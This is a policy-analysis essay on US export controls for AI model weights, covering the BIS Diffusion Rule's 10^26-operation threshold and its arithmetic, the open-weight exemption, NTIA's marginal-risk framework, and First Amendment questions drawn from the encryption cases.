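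By late 2026, the government and the developers were paying more attention to who could use American models and how. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to look for suspicious accounts, share what they found, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history to make it harder to extract a model's reasoning. As of mid-October, the government had not responded to the distillation allegations by adding the Chinese companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. But in November it introduced new limits on the companies' access to chips while American developers were restricting access to their own models' outputs, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes.

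The government could try to close the API route by licensing access to the running model as well as to its weights. Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* how the Commerce Department did this for two models on June 12, 2026. The department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, and counted use of the models on Anthropic's servers as an export. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

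## The case for a threshold of 10^26 operations, and how it was to be revised

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was writing a control mainly for models that nobody had released yet. It could not restrict these by name, as the Commerce Department could with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because both already existed, so it needed a test that developers could apply in advance. It chose the number of training operations, which developers of advanced models fix at the start of a project as their "compute budget".

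### From reporting to licensing

Before the US government adopted the number 10^26, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper from July 2023, offered it as an example of a threshold above which a model might have dangerous capabilities. According to the paper, such a threshold is simple and objective, and a developer knows before training whether a model will cross it. Because computing is expensive, a developer that crosses the threshold can probably also afford to comply with regulation. The paper estimates that 10^26 operations would cost nearly $100 million or more.

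The paper also suggests using the number to exempt all smaller models, so that academics and small companies would not have to wonder whether the rules covered them. For that purpose, the number can be set anywhere at or below the point where models become dangerous. BIS did not claim in 2025 that 10^26 operations was low enough, since it believed that models below it had already shown worrying abilities.

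President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the number legal force in October 2023. For any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, companies had to report to the Commerce Department their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained powerful models, and 10^26 was part of the initial test for which models counted.

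Both uses were provisional. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace the number with better technical conditions and update them as necessary. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that experts did not know how to define a sufficiently dangerous model (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*).

Scharre also reported how an official explained the number in a briefing before the order came out. The administration wanted a threshold that would exclude current models but probably cover the next generation. The research organization Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, then the most capable public model, with about a fifth of the threshold compute. Epoch also found that training compute had been doubling every six months. At that rate, a developer at GPT-4's level would reach the threshold in about 14 months.

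The Diffusion Rule used the same number to decide which weights needed a license. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the order only for its definition of model weights and does not say that the threshold came from it. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the Commerce Department was responsible for carrying out both policies. But BIS gave its own reasons for the number, and it needed them because a mistake does more harm in a licensing rule than in a reporting rule. If the threshold was too low, some developers would file reports about harmless models under the reporting rule, while under the licensing rule BIS would ordinarily refuse to let foreign companies in most of the world hold those models.

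The Diffusion Rule's licensing requirement would also have given companies that expected to sell weights abroad a stronger reason to stay below the threshold than reporting did. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had warned in 2023, in Henshall's article, that companies might aim for similar performance with less compute to avoid reporting.

BIS did not carry over the order's lower threshold for biological models. This is odd, because BIS's own examples of dangerous models included one trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, which might help non-experts make weapons. A developer who had to report a biological model trained with 10^24 operations under the order could have exported its weights without a license under ECCN 4E091.

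### Why BIS drew the line at 10^26

BIS did not set the threshold lower because smaller models were already stored worldwide and available from foreign developers, which anyone could check in January 2025. This also helps explain why an export control might need a higher threshold than other AI regulation. An export control achieves little once the buyer can get something equivalent from another country. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and those duties can still work when copies of a model exist elsewhere, because they apply to companies offering models in the EU.

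The rule would affect far fewer developers at 10^26 operations than at 10^25. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies, some of them European, had spent more than $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cited estimates of about 30 public models above 10^25 operations and two above 10^26.

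BIS's observation about existing models does not cover every new one. A developer could train a closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations that was better than any model already stored abroad. Leaving its weights uncontrolled makes sense only if a model just below the threshold cannot be much more capable than older models of similar size. That depends on how well compute measures capability.

BIS's other reason was a forecast by government experts that models trained with 10^26 operations would make serious harm easier. For the general claim that AI might make weapons easier to develop, BIS cited a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a report from the Department of Homeland Security. For the claim about 10^26 operations, it cited only the experts' agreement and described no test of a model that size. Few such models existed to test, and a count three months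 later included only two public ones.

A threshold above existing models can hardly avoid this problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on work by Heim and Koessler, compares three options. It warns that a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover new capabilities that are hard to predict, while one at the frontier, then about 10^25, would cover models that might already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but could burden developers unnecessarily. Either of the lower thresholds would have required BIS to control models it thought were already beyond control, so it had to rely on a prediction.

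The two reasons support a threshold above the training compute of 2024's models and no higher than that of the generation expected to be dangerous. They do not show that 10^26 was better than 7 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, because no forecast of this kind could be so precise. A round number that developers already knew was a reasonable choice. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described 10^26 as the standard that had emerged for additional scrutiny. Having a common standard made compliance simpler, but its wide use is not further evidence that models become dangerous at 10^26.

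### What 10^26 operations take

The threshold's effect depended on who could afford to reach it. One Nvidia H100 chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, or about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, by the conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

Suppose a developer has 25,000 H100s and gets 40 percent of their top speed during training:

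- Each chip performs 0.4 × 990 trillion, or 396 trillion, operations per second.
- The whole cluster performs 25,000 times as many, or about 9.9 × 10^18 per second.
- Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives about 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days.

At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The 1,700 chips that a buyer in most countries could import each year without a license would take almost five years. A country that put its entire default cap of 50,000 chips into one cluster could finish in about 58 days. BIS intended that cap to keep countries short of the frontier through 2027, so it evidently expected the frontier to move well beyond 10^26 by then.

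The 25,000-chip run uses about 70 million chip-hours. If it cost $100 million, the figure in *Frontier AI Regulation*, each chip-hour would cost about $1.40. RAND put GPT-4's training cost at $78 million. If GPT-4 used a fifth of the threshold compute, a run at the threshold would cost about $390 million at the same price per operation. Both estimates are rough, but on either one the threshold would have excluded most universities and small companies.

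Because the threshold was a fixed number of operations, it would become easier to reach as better hardware reduced the time and money needed to perform them. Operations count the same regardless of the length of the numbers, but a chip of a given TPP can perform roughly twice as many with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A developer that could train entirely with 8-bit numbers might therefore finish the same run in about 58 days, and faster chips would shorten it further.

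### The growth forecast in the chip limits

BIS's chip limits imply a forecast of training compute, although it never published one. The limits for companies that had passed its security review rose over time. BIS studied how quickly the clusters needed for the most advanced models were likely to grow, and set these limits about 12 months behind that expected growth.

Moving the limits back a year therefore shows what BIS expected at the frontier. The last column of the table gives the operations each cluster could perform in 117 days at 40 percent of top speed.

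| Period of the limit | Limit in TPP | H100 equivalents | When BIS expected the frontier to need this | Operations in 117 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | Early 2024 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Early 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 | Early 2025 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | Early 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The limit tripled in the first year and grew about 2.7 times in the second. BIS seems to have set the limits in chips and then converted them to TPP, because every quarterly limit is an exact multiple of 10,000 chips at 15,825 TPP each. The limit rose by 20,000 chips a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter until early 2027, then stayed level for the rest of the year. The quarterly figures therefore lie on straight lines between yearly estimates, so only the yearly growth is much use for understanding the forecast.

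Measurements of past training runs show faster growth. Kumar and Manning cite research that found the compute used to train a model had grown by a factor of four to five each year over the previous decade. Epoch's doubling time of six months amounts to a factor of four each year. But these figures are for operations, whereas BIS's limits are on hardware. A developer can increase operations without adding hardware by training for longer, using the chips more efficiently or switching to numbers with fewer bits. If hardware tripled each year and operations grew 4.5 times, each unit of hardware would have to perform 50 percent more operations each year. A developer could do that once by extending a 117-day run to 175 days, but it could not keep lengthening runs at that rate for many years.

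For their own forecast, Kumar and Manning considered all the computing that companies use to train and run AI. One estimate, which included expected growth in the supply of chips, in their efficiency and in the share of them used for AI, had this total growing by a factor of 3.4 a year. The amount used for training had historically grown by a factor of 6.3 a year. They averaged the two figures, giving the lower one three times as much weight, and arrived at about 4.1. BIS's forecast was closer to the lower estimate.

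If frontier clusters had grown by a factor of 4.5 a year, faster than BIS expected, its chip limits would have fallen about 16 months behind. If the frontier needed 120,000 H100s in early 2025, as BIS expected, it would have needed 320,000 about eight months later, in the autumn. BIS did not plan to allow that many until early 2027. The chip controls would therefore have been stricter than BIS intended, though the agency planned to review the limits every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense.

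Even under BIS's slower forecast, a developer with the largest cluster in the table could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days, and 13 times as many in 117 days. A threshold meant for the next generation of models in January 2025 would therefore have been far below the frontier a year later.

A fixed threshold would also have covered many more models over time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 7 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 45 to 148 for the last figure. Some of these models would not have needed licenses because their weights were public or they were outside US jurisdiction. Even so, a fixed threshold would have made it harder each year for BIS to keep its promise of a "highly focused" control that left most AI technology alone.

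### How the threshold could change

BIS could change the threshold by amending the regulation. Kumar and Manning point out that the agency could have lowered it as well as raised it. BIS could also have acted quickly, since the Export Control Reform Act allowed it to issue such rules without first seeking public comment.

BIS also promised to consider better measures of capability as they became available, but it set no date for doing so and did not say what would count as better. Unlike the chip limits, the weights threshold had no annual review. LawAI, a legal research group, argued in comments on a draft California report on AI policy that any compute threshold will eventually become obsolete, so thresholds should be easy to update quickly and regularly. BIS had the legal power to update its threshold quickly, but nothing in the rule required it to do so regularly.

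Testing models for dangerous abilities could provide a better measure. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 directing agencies to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. Officials could use that access to run the tests. But a developer wouldn't know the results until it had trained the model, whereas it can count the planned operations before buying any chips. The government could combine the two methods by using compute to choose which models to test, then deciding from the results which weights to control.

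The Note 2 exclusion could raise the threshold without any amendment. If N is the number of operations needed to match the best open model with published methods, a closed model was controlled only if its training operations were at least as large as both 10^26 and N. The working threshold was therefore the larger of the two:

working threshold = max(10^26, N)

The following sequence shows how this would have worked. The figures are invented.

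| Event | Operations needed to match the best open model | Working threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The rule takes effect | 4 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| A developer publishes a much stronger model | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Researchers publish a method that halves the operations needed | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |
| A developer uses that method to train and publish a still stronger model | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |

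In the first row, N is below 10^26, so the exclusion applies only to models that the heading already leaves out, and the threshold does not change. In the second row, the open model raises the threshold. In the third, the provision against lowering the number as algorithms improve keeps the threshold the same. The last row is less certain because the regulation did not specify how to combine a new open model with a new method. On the most natural reading, the threshold stays at 3 × 10^26, and on any reading, no value of N could bring it below 10^26.

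The upward movement follows from BIS's view that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one were free. It also let the control narrow as the technology spread, so long as open developers kept using more compute. If they instead caught up through more efficient training, the exclusion would do little to narrow the control. Suppose an open model beat every closed model but could be matched with only 5 × 10^25 operations. The working threshold would stay at 10^26, and a company would still need a license to export a weaker closed model trained with 1.2 × 10^26, even though nobody would have reason to steal it.

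More efficient training would also allow developers to produce dangerous models below the threshold. Suppose BIS was right about what 10^26 operations could produce in January 2025, and the operations needed for the same abilities then halved every year. By January 2027, a developer could produce an equally dangerous model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations and export its weights freely. *Frontier AI Regulation* had anticipated this problem in 2023 and suggested a threshold that would fall by a formula as new models did better on standard tests. In this example, such a formula would have reduced the threshold to 2.5 × 10^25, whereas Note 2 could only raise it.

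A threshold that would never be lowered gave exporters some useful certainty, since a company that had legally copied a model to ten countries would not discover a year later that it needed licenses to move the copies. There is also a practical argument against lowering it, which follows from BIS's original reason for ruling out a lower threshold. Controlling weights does little good once they have spread legally around the world. But that argument applies only to existing models. BIS could still have applied a lower threshold to models trained after a certain date.

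A better defense of the 10^26 floor is that more efficient training helps every developer. If a dangerous ability takes a quarter of the compute it once did, more foreign developers can produce it, and an American license requirement becomes less useful. A falling threshold makes more sense for a regulator that oversees every developer in its own market. This defense is strongest when efficient methods are public. When an American developer keeps its methods private, it may be the only one able to build such a model with so little compute. Its weights are then the kind BIS wanted to protect, but the fixed floor would have left them uncontrolled until BIS amended the rule.

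BIS could also have tied the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run to date and found that it would cover a fairly steady number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. BIS did something similar with chips, whose limits rose with the expected frontier. But such a threshold would release older weights from control because a few developers had trained larger models, even if the older model was still dangerous and no open model could match it. Note 2 would have kept those weights under control, which suits a policy meant to prevent theft better than one meant to limit paperwork.

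BIS had no occasion to use Note 2 in a licensing decision, because it never enforced the rule.

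## The case for exempting open-weight models, and the case against it

Note 2 could raise the threshold only because developers could publish weights without a license, no matter how many operations they had used in training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained this exemption in one passage of the preamble, where it qualified its conclusions with "at present", "currently", "for now" and "today".

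### The reasons BIS gave

BIS began by noting that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exemption let through no existing model that the control would otherwise have caught. But for the same reason, applying the threshold to open models too would have done little harm. It would not have interfered with any release up to that point, and the requirement would have been in place before anyone published a larger model.

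BIS also judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, so an adversary would gain less by downloading an open model than by stealing a closed one. This judgment was about the models of January 2025, but the exemption had no end date or capability limit.

BIS then described the benefits of publishing weights, which makes them available to people who could never train a large model or negotiate access to one. Its examples included small independent groups that study how to make models safer or defend against cyberattacks. Small companies with expertise that the leading developers lack also benefit, and BIS said such companies had used open weights to build many of the best translation apps. Governments and outside researchers can examine open models for dangers and work on remedies.

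Far fewer people can use closed weights than open ones: the developer, companies that negotiate with it, and thieves. This difference is the most important part of BIS's reasoning. A license requirement for closed weights would mainly affect a few companies, most of which could use an API instead, while the same requirement for open weights would cut off everyone who relies on free downloads. BIS concluded that the benefits of unlicensed publication outweighed the risks "for now".

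The benefits BIS described came from models below the threshold, since it knew of no open models above it. It is less clear how much small groups would gain from free access to a model above the threshold. Just holding a trillion 16-bit weights in memory takes 25 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small translation company could rent the chips or store each weight with fewer bits, but it might do just as well with a smaller model that BIS had no plan to control. Safety researchers have a stronger case for access to the largest models, because their dangers most need study and researchers cannot examine the weights through an API.

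### The test of marginal risk

BIS cited a report on open models that another part of the Commerce Department had published six months earlier. Executive Order 14110 had told the department to study the subject, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments before writing the report. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency tried to separate the effects of publishing weights from the effects of AI in general. It counted a risk or benefit as "marginal" only if it met three conditions:

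1. It is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk or benefit from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models.
3. It comes from models that developers may publish in the future, over and above those already public.

In an invented example, amateurs trying to make a certain weapon succeed in 10 of every 1,000 attempts with search engines and textbooks, 12 with a new closed model behind an API, and 15 with the best existing open model. If the developer published the new model, they would succeed in 16. The existing open model matters because amateurs could still use it if the new one were not published. Stopping the release would therefore prevent one success in 1,000 attempts, rather than the six found by comparing the published model with search engines and textbooks.

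The test is sensible for a single release, but it can mislead over a series of them. If ten developers in turn each published a model that added one success, each could correctly say that its own release made little difference. Together they would have raised the number from 15 to 25. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one, but the three conditions do not limit the total.

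When NTIA applied the test in 2024, it said that no current model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information on the internet did. An attacker would also need laboratory equipment and practical skill. NTIA thought the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear and probably varied with the kind of attack and the attacker's existing skill. Free hacking tools were already common, and in the near term open models might help attackers most with phishing and other kinds of deception. Some of the clearest harms came from small models, which people were using to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. A restriction on the largest models would not have covered these small ones.

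NTIA acknowledged that this evidence is limited. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so their results are little help in predicting how dangerous the next release will be. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release, when a restriction could no longer help.

### Monitoring, and when to act

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and leaving them alone or actively promoting them. It recommended monitoring because the evidence did not show that restrictions were justified, but did not rule out that they could be in the future.

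NTIA did see a case for restricting open-weight models. Limits on models trained on biological data could make biological weapons harder to design, and limits on the most advanced models could keep countries of concern from building on American work. But a restriction would slow research into safety and bias, and might push investment and skilled people to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing similar models, the danger would remain. A ban would also remove the open models that researchers could study to find out whether a ban was needed.

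The agency's public summary was warmer towards openness than this balance suggests. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as supporting the wide availability of powerful models' key components. The full report also proposed a procedure for deciding when to stop supporting it. For each serious risk, the government would choose:

- indicators, which might be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to affect the outside world, or social, such as how easily people can obtain materials for a weapon;
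- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of possible responses if the indicator reached its threshold.

The most useful indicators would give advance warning. NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed models within months or years, so tests of closed models could show what open models would later be able to do. It called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway." Restrictions work best during this period, because once an open model has the ability, it may be impossible to remove that model from circulation.

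Suppose a closed model shows a dangerous ability, and open models usually match closed ones after 12 months. If the government needs four months to test the ability and six to write a rule, the rule would be ready two months before open models caught up. If they caught up in eight months, it would be two months late. With less time, officials have to prepare a response before they are sure they will need it. NTIA left the government to choose the thresholds, and said that in 2024 the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

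BIS's forecast about models trained with 10^26 operations looks like the kind of warning NTIA had in mind. If the forecast was right about closed models, BIS had reason to expect the same of open models later and could have started preparing. It promised to keep monitoring open models and to assess what action might be necessary if the risks grew. But when it explained the exemption, it did not name an indicator, set a threshold or say what it would do if an open model crossed one. BIS followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, but did less to follow its advice to prepare for restricting them.

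### The rule on published information

BIS also called the exemption "consistent with its general practice". Under Section 734.7 of the export regulations, unclassified technology and software are generally exempt once they are "published", meaning that someone has made them available to the public without restricting further distribution, such as by posting them on a public website. Note 1 used the same definition. Most open weights would therefore have been exempt even without Note 1, and BIS would have had to change or override the general rule to control them.

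The wording left it unclear whether some open-weight models were exempt. According to *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, that depended on the terms of a model's license. NTIA had noted that some developers forbid certain uses or limit redistribution. A developer that let people download a model but not redistribute it might not have "published" it in the legal sense. If so, BIS would have controlled weights whose developer tried to limit their spread, while exempting weights released without conditions.

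The exclusion for published information resembles an exception in US sanctions law for books, films and other "informational materials". A post on the Harvard Law Review blog in June 2026 describes both as ways of putting First Amendment values into regulations. It also suggests that Anthropic might plausibly have used section 734.7 against the Commerce Department's order on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, since the section exempts widely disseminated software. That would extend the idea considerably, because Anthropic's customers could use the models but not download the weights.

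### The encryption cases

The government once controlled published software and had trouble defending the policy in court. In the 1990s it required licenses to export encryption programs, which scramble messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. The controls covered encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, even if its author had already posted it online, but they did not cover the same code printed in a book.

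Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program. The State Department, which then ran the export controls, told him he needed a license, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in his favor. The judges held that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license before publication was therefore a prior restraint, which means making people get official permission before they speak. Courts allow prior restraints only with strong procedural protections, but the export rules set no firm deadline for a final decision and made little provision for court review.

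Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code but would need a license for the electronic version. In 2000 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the controls were constitutional. The court accepted that the government could regulate what a program does, but only if it showed that the harm was real and that the regulation would reduce it.

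The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that challenged the encryption controls, says these cases helped establish that "code is speech". It now makes the same argument against export controls on language models. But the cases are weaker precedents than that slogan implies. The court in San Francisco withdrew the Bernstein decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls before they ruled. Neither court decided whether software that only a machine can read has the same protection.

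### Are model weights speech?

Programmers can learn ideas by reading source code, but nobody can learn much by reading the trillion numbers that make up a model's weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues on this basis that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI models, similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

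An article in Lawfare, a national security law journal, takes the opposite view, arguing that courts should treat language models as a form of pure speech because developers make them out of human expression and the models in turn represent expressive activity. A law aimed at them would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. The article concedes that this is contestable. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that a chatbot can express opinions that neither its developer nor its user holds, which makes its output hard to describe as one person communicating with another. But it does not rule out that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

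The argument based on how people use weights seems stronger than the one based on what weights are made of. Researchers exchange weights to test one another's findings, and a court might protect that exchange even if it did not regard the numbers as speech, though how far it would go is uncertain. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models.

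BIS would have had particular difficulty defending a license requirement for publishing weights if a court applied the standards from the encryption cases. The judges in Bernstein's case faulted the encryption rules partly for lacking court review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, although a court could still hear a constitutional claim. BIS would also have needed to show a real danger, and a publisher could have quoted the Commerce Department's own 2024 report, which found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Licensing a private sale of closed weights is easier to defend because it looks more like ordinary trade regulation.

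### The inconsistency objection

Whatever its legal advantages, the exemption had a strange result. BIS could deny an American developer a license to sell its best model's weights to a cloud provider in Warsaw because someone might steal them from the provider. The developer could then lawfully post the same weights online for anyone to download, including the Chinese military and the terrorist group in BIS's own example.

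BIS's reasons for being strict about closed weights apply even more strongly to publication, which makes a permanent leak certain. If the Warsaw provider had a 2 percent chance of losing the weights, BIS would ordinarily have forbidden that risk while allowing the developer to publish the weights for everyone.

The weakness of open models in January 2025 does not resolve this objection, because the exemption did not require models to be weak. A developer could have trained a model with 10^27 operations, found in its own tests that the model gave expert help with biological weapons, and published it without a license. BIS could have exempted published models only up to a certain level of ability, or for only a year at a time. It did neither, and under Note 2, publishing a model also loosened the control on other companies' weights.

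NTIA itself had described why publication is so hard to reverse. It recounted how the French company Mistral released a model through BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single website can withdraw it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current governance systems are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards people can bypass. By July 2026 the objection was more pressing because Moonshot had published Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that even skeptical observers thought the model was about level with the best models of early 2026.

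### How a defender of the exemption can reply

Commercial developers seldom publish their best models. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training usually wants to sell access, and publishing the weights would let competitors sell it too. NTIA observed that even developers known for open releases did not always publish their most advanced work. Anthropic had released no open-weight model by July 2026, as Masnick (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. On this view, few developers would publish their weights out of frustration at being refused a license.

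This describes the leading companies well, but a developer slightly behind them has different incentives. It may publish to attract users or to weaken a competitor that charges for access, and outside programmers may then improve its model for free. One release is also enough to make an ability available to everyone. If ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 percent.

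BIS could also change the rule when the facts changed. This reply became weaker a week after BIS issued the rule, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order had required developers to submit reports that could have warned BIS of a dangerous model before its developer published it.

When the government does have warning, BIS can immediately impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without writing a new rule, as another article in Lawfare explains. Such a letter might stop a planned release, though it would invite Bernstein's argument about prior restraint. Neither a letter nor a new rule could retrieve a file that the developer had already published.

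The best reply is that BIS was weighing benefits as well as dangers. A sale to one company in Warsaw mainly benefits the buyer and the seller. Publication helps attackers, but it also helps researchers, small businesses and defenders everywhere, so it can be worth a larger risk. A government could therefore reasonably permit the more dangerous act. But the balance depends on the model, and the exemption covered models for which it differs. Wide access to a model that finds software flaws may help defenders as much as attackers, while few people outside specialist laboratories could make good use of a model whose most unusual ability is designing pathogens.

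BIS's reasons justified exempting the open models that existed in January 2025, but not every open model published later. Its promise to keep monitoring was useful only if it was prepared to act before a model was released.

### How the government could control open weights

The Trump administration at first opposed controls on open-weight models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, contrasted its position with earlier talk in Washington of a ban on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). By July 2026 the administration was considering limits. Masnick reports that Nvidia organized an open letter against them, that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and that Anthropic did not sign it. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed with the letter that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that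 developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

An ordinary export license works poorly for open weights because it depends on knowing who the recipient is. An article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access. The license would also do little about misuse inside the United States. The article recommends deciding model by model.

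Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. The last chokepoint for the weights themselves is just before release. NTIA had listed several restrictions that a government could apply then, including staged release, in which the developer gradually widens access while studying the effects. This would have fit BIS's plan for advanced models to spread in stages. Vetted researchers could have received the weights first, and the public later if tests found no serious danger.

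Any requirement to get permission before publishing would still have to survive in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that the government should build First Amendment protections into a licensing system even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Under that ruling, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and to block a film, it must promptly go to court and prove its case.

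For model weights, this might mean that a developer planning to publish a model above a certain level of ability would notify the government and give it 60 days to run tests. The developer could then publish unless the tests found a serious danger and the government persuaded a judge to block the release. Officials would need tests ready in advance, and judges would need a way to examine evidence about weapons without making it public.

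## The case against controlling weights, the US repeal and China's similar draft

The Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, so it restricted only models whose developers were already keeping the weights private. Critics doubted that licensing would stop thieves and that compute was a good measure of capability. They also had reasons to oppose a control on weights even with a well-designed threshold.

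The public argument in 2025 was mostly about chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, asked for a "significant rethink" of the rule and complained that the Biden administration had not formally consulted the industry. The association did not discuss the weights control in its comment, but several of its other complaints also apply to that control because it used the same list of allies, headquarters test and license exception as the chip controls.

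### Developers' own interest in security

A closed developer has a strong commercial reason to guard its weights, because a competitor that obtained them could offer the same service without paying for the training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) itself believed that developers closely guarded their best weights, so a critic could say the control added paperwork to precautions that companies would take anyway.

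Supporters of tighter security thought this was not enough. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* asked the government to secure key models stored abroad, because stealing weights would give an adversary a "compute shortcut". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* listed the growing importance of weight security among the factors officials should consider when updating the rules.

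A developer's own losses can also be much smaller than the harm a theft does to everyone else. Suppose a security measure would prevent a 1 percent chance of a theft that would cost the developer $2 billion in lost sales and do $20 billion of harm to other people. The measure is worth $20 million to the developer and $220 million to everyone, including the developer. If it costs $50 million, a developer that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

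This is a good argument for making developers meet a security standard, but not for requiring them to get a license. A standard could apply to every copy of the weights, including those in the United States, whereas the rule set security conditions only for some copies abroad.

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, wanted to keep the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it told the Commerce Department that it "strongly supports" the framework and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it. But it opened the comment by citing competition with China and chip smuggling as its reasons, and its public summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), also put the American lead in computing first. Anthropic's support suggests that it could accept the weights control, but is weaker evidence that it thought the control necessary.

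### Hosting models abroad

BIS wanted the best American weights to be stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions", as quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. American companies had to pay to meet those conditions at each foreign site, and cloud providers from countries outside the list of allies usually couldn't get the weights at all.

The result was a mismatch between the controls on chips and on models. A Polish provider could import about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a license, enough to hold 68 copies of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights at 25 chips per copy. But the provider would have needed a license, which BIS would ordinarily refuse, to put even one copy of a controlled American model on those chips.

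The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to define "headquartered" and give companies a way to confirm where their headquarters were for legal purposes. This mattered at least as much for weights as for chips, since both the license exception and the presumption of denial depended on where a company was headquartered. A business with offices in several countries might not have known which rules applied to it.

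The association also doubted that BIS had the resources to carry out the rule. Delays would have been especially harmful for weights, because models become outdated quickly. If a developer replaces its best model every 12 months and BIS takes six months to approve a foreign host, the host has the model for only six of the 12 months before it is replaced.

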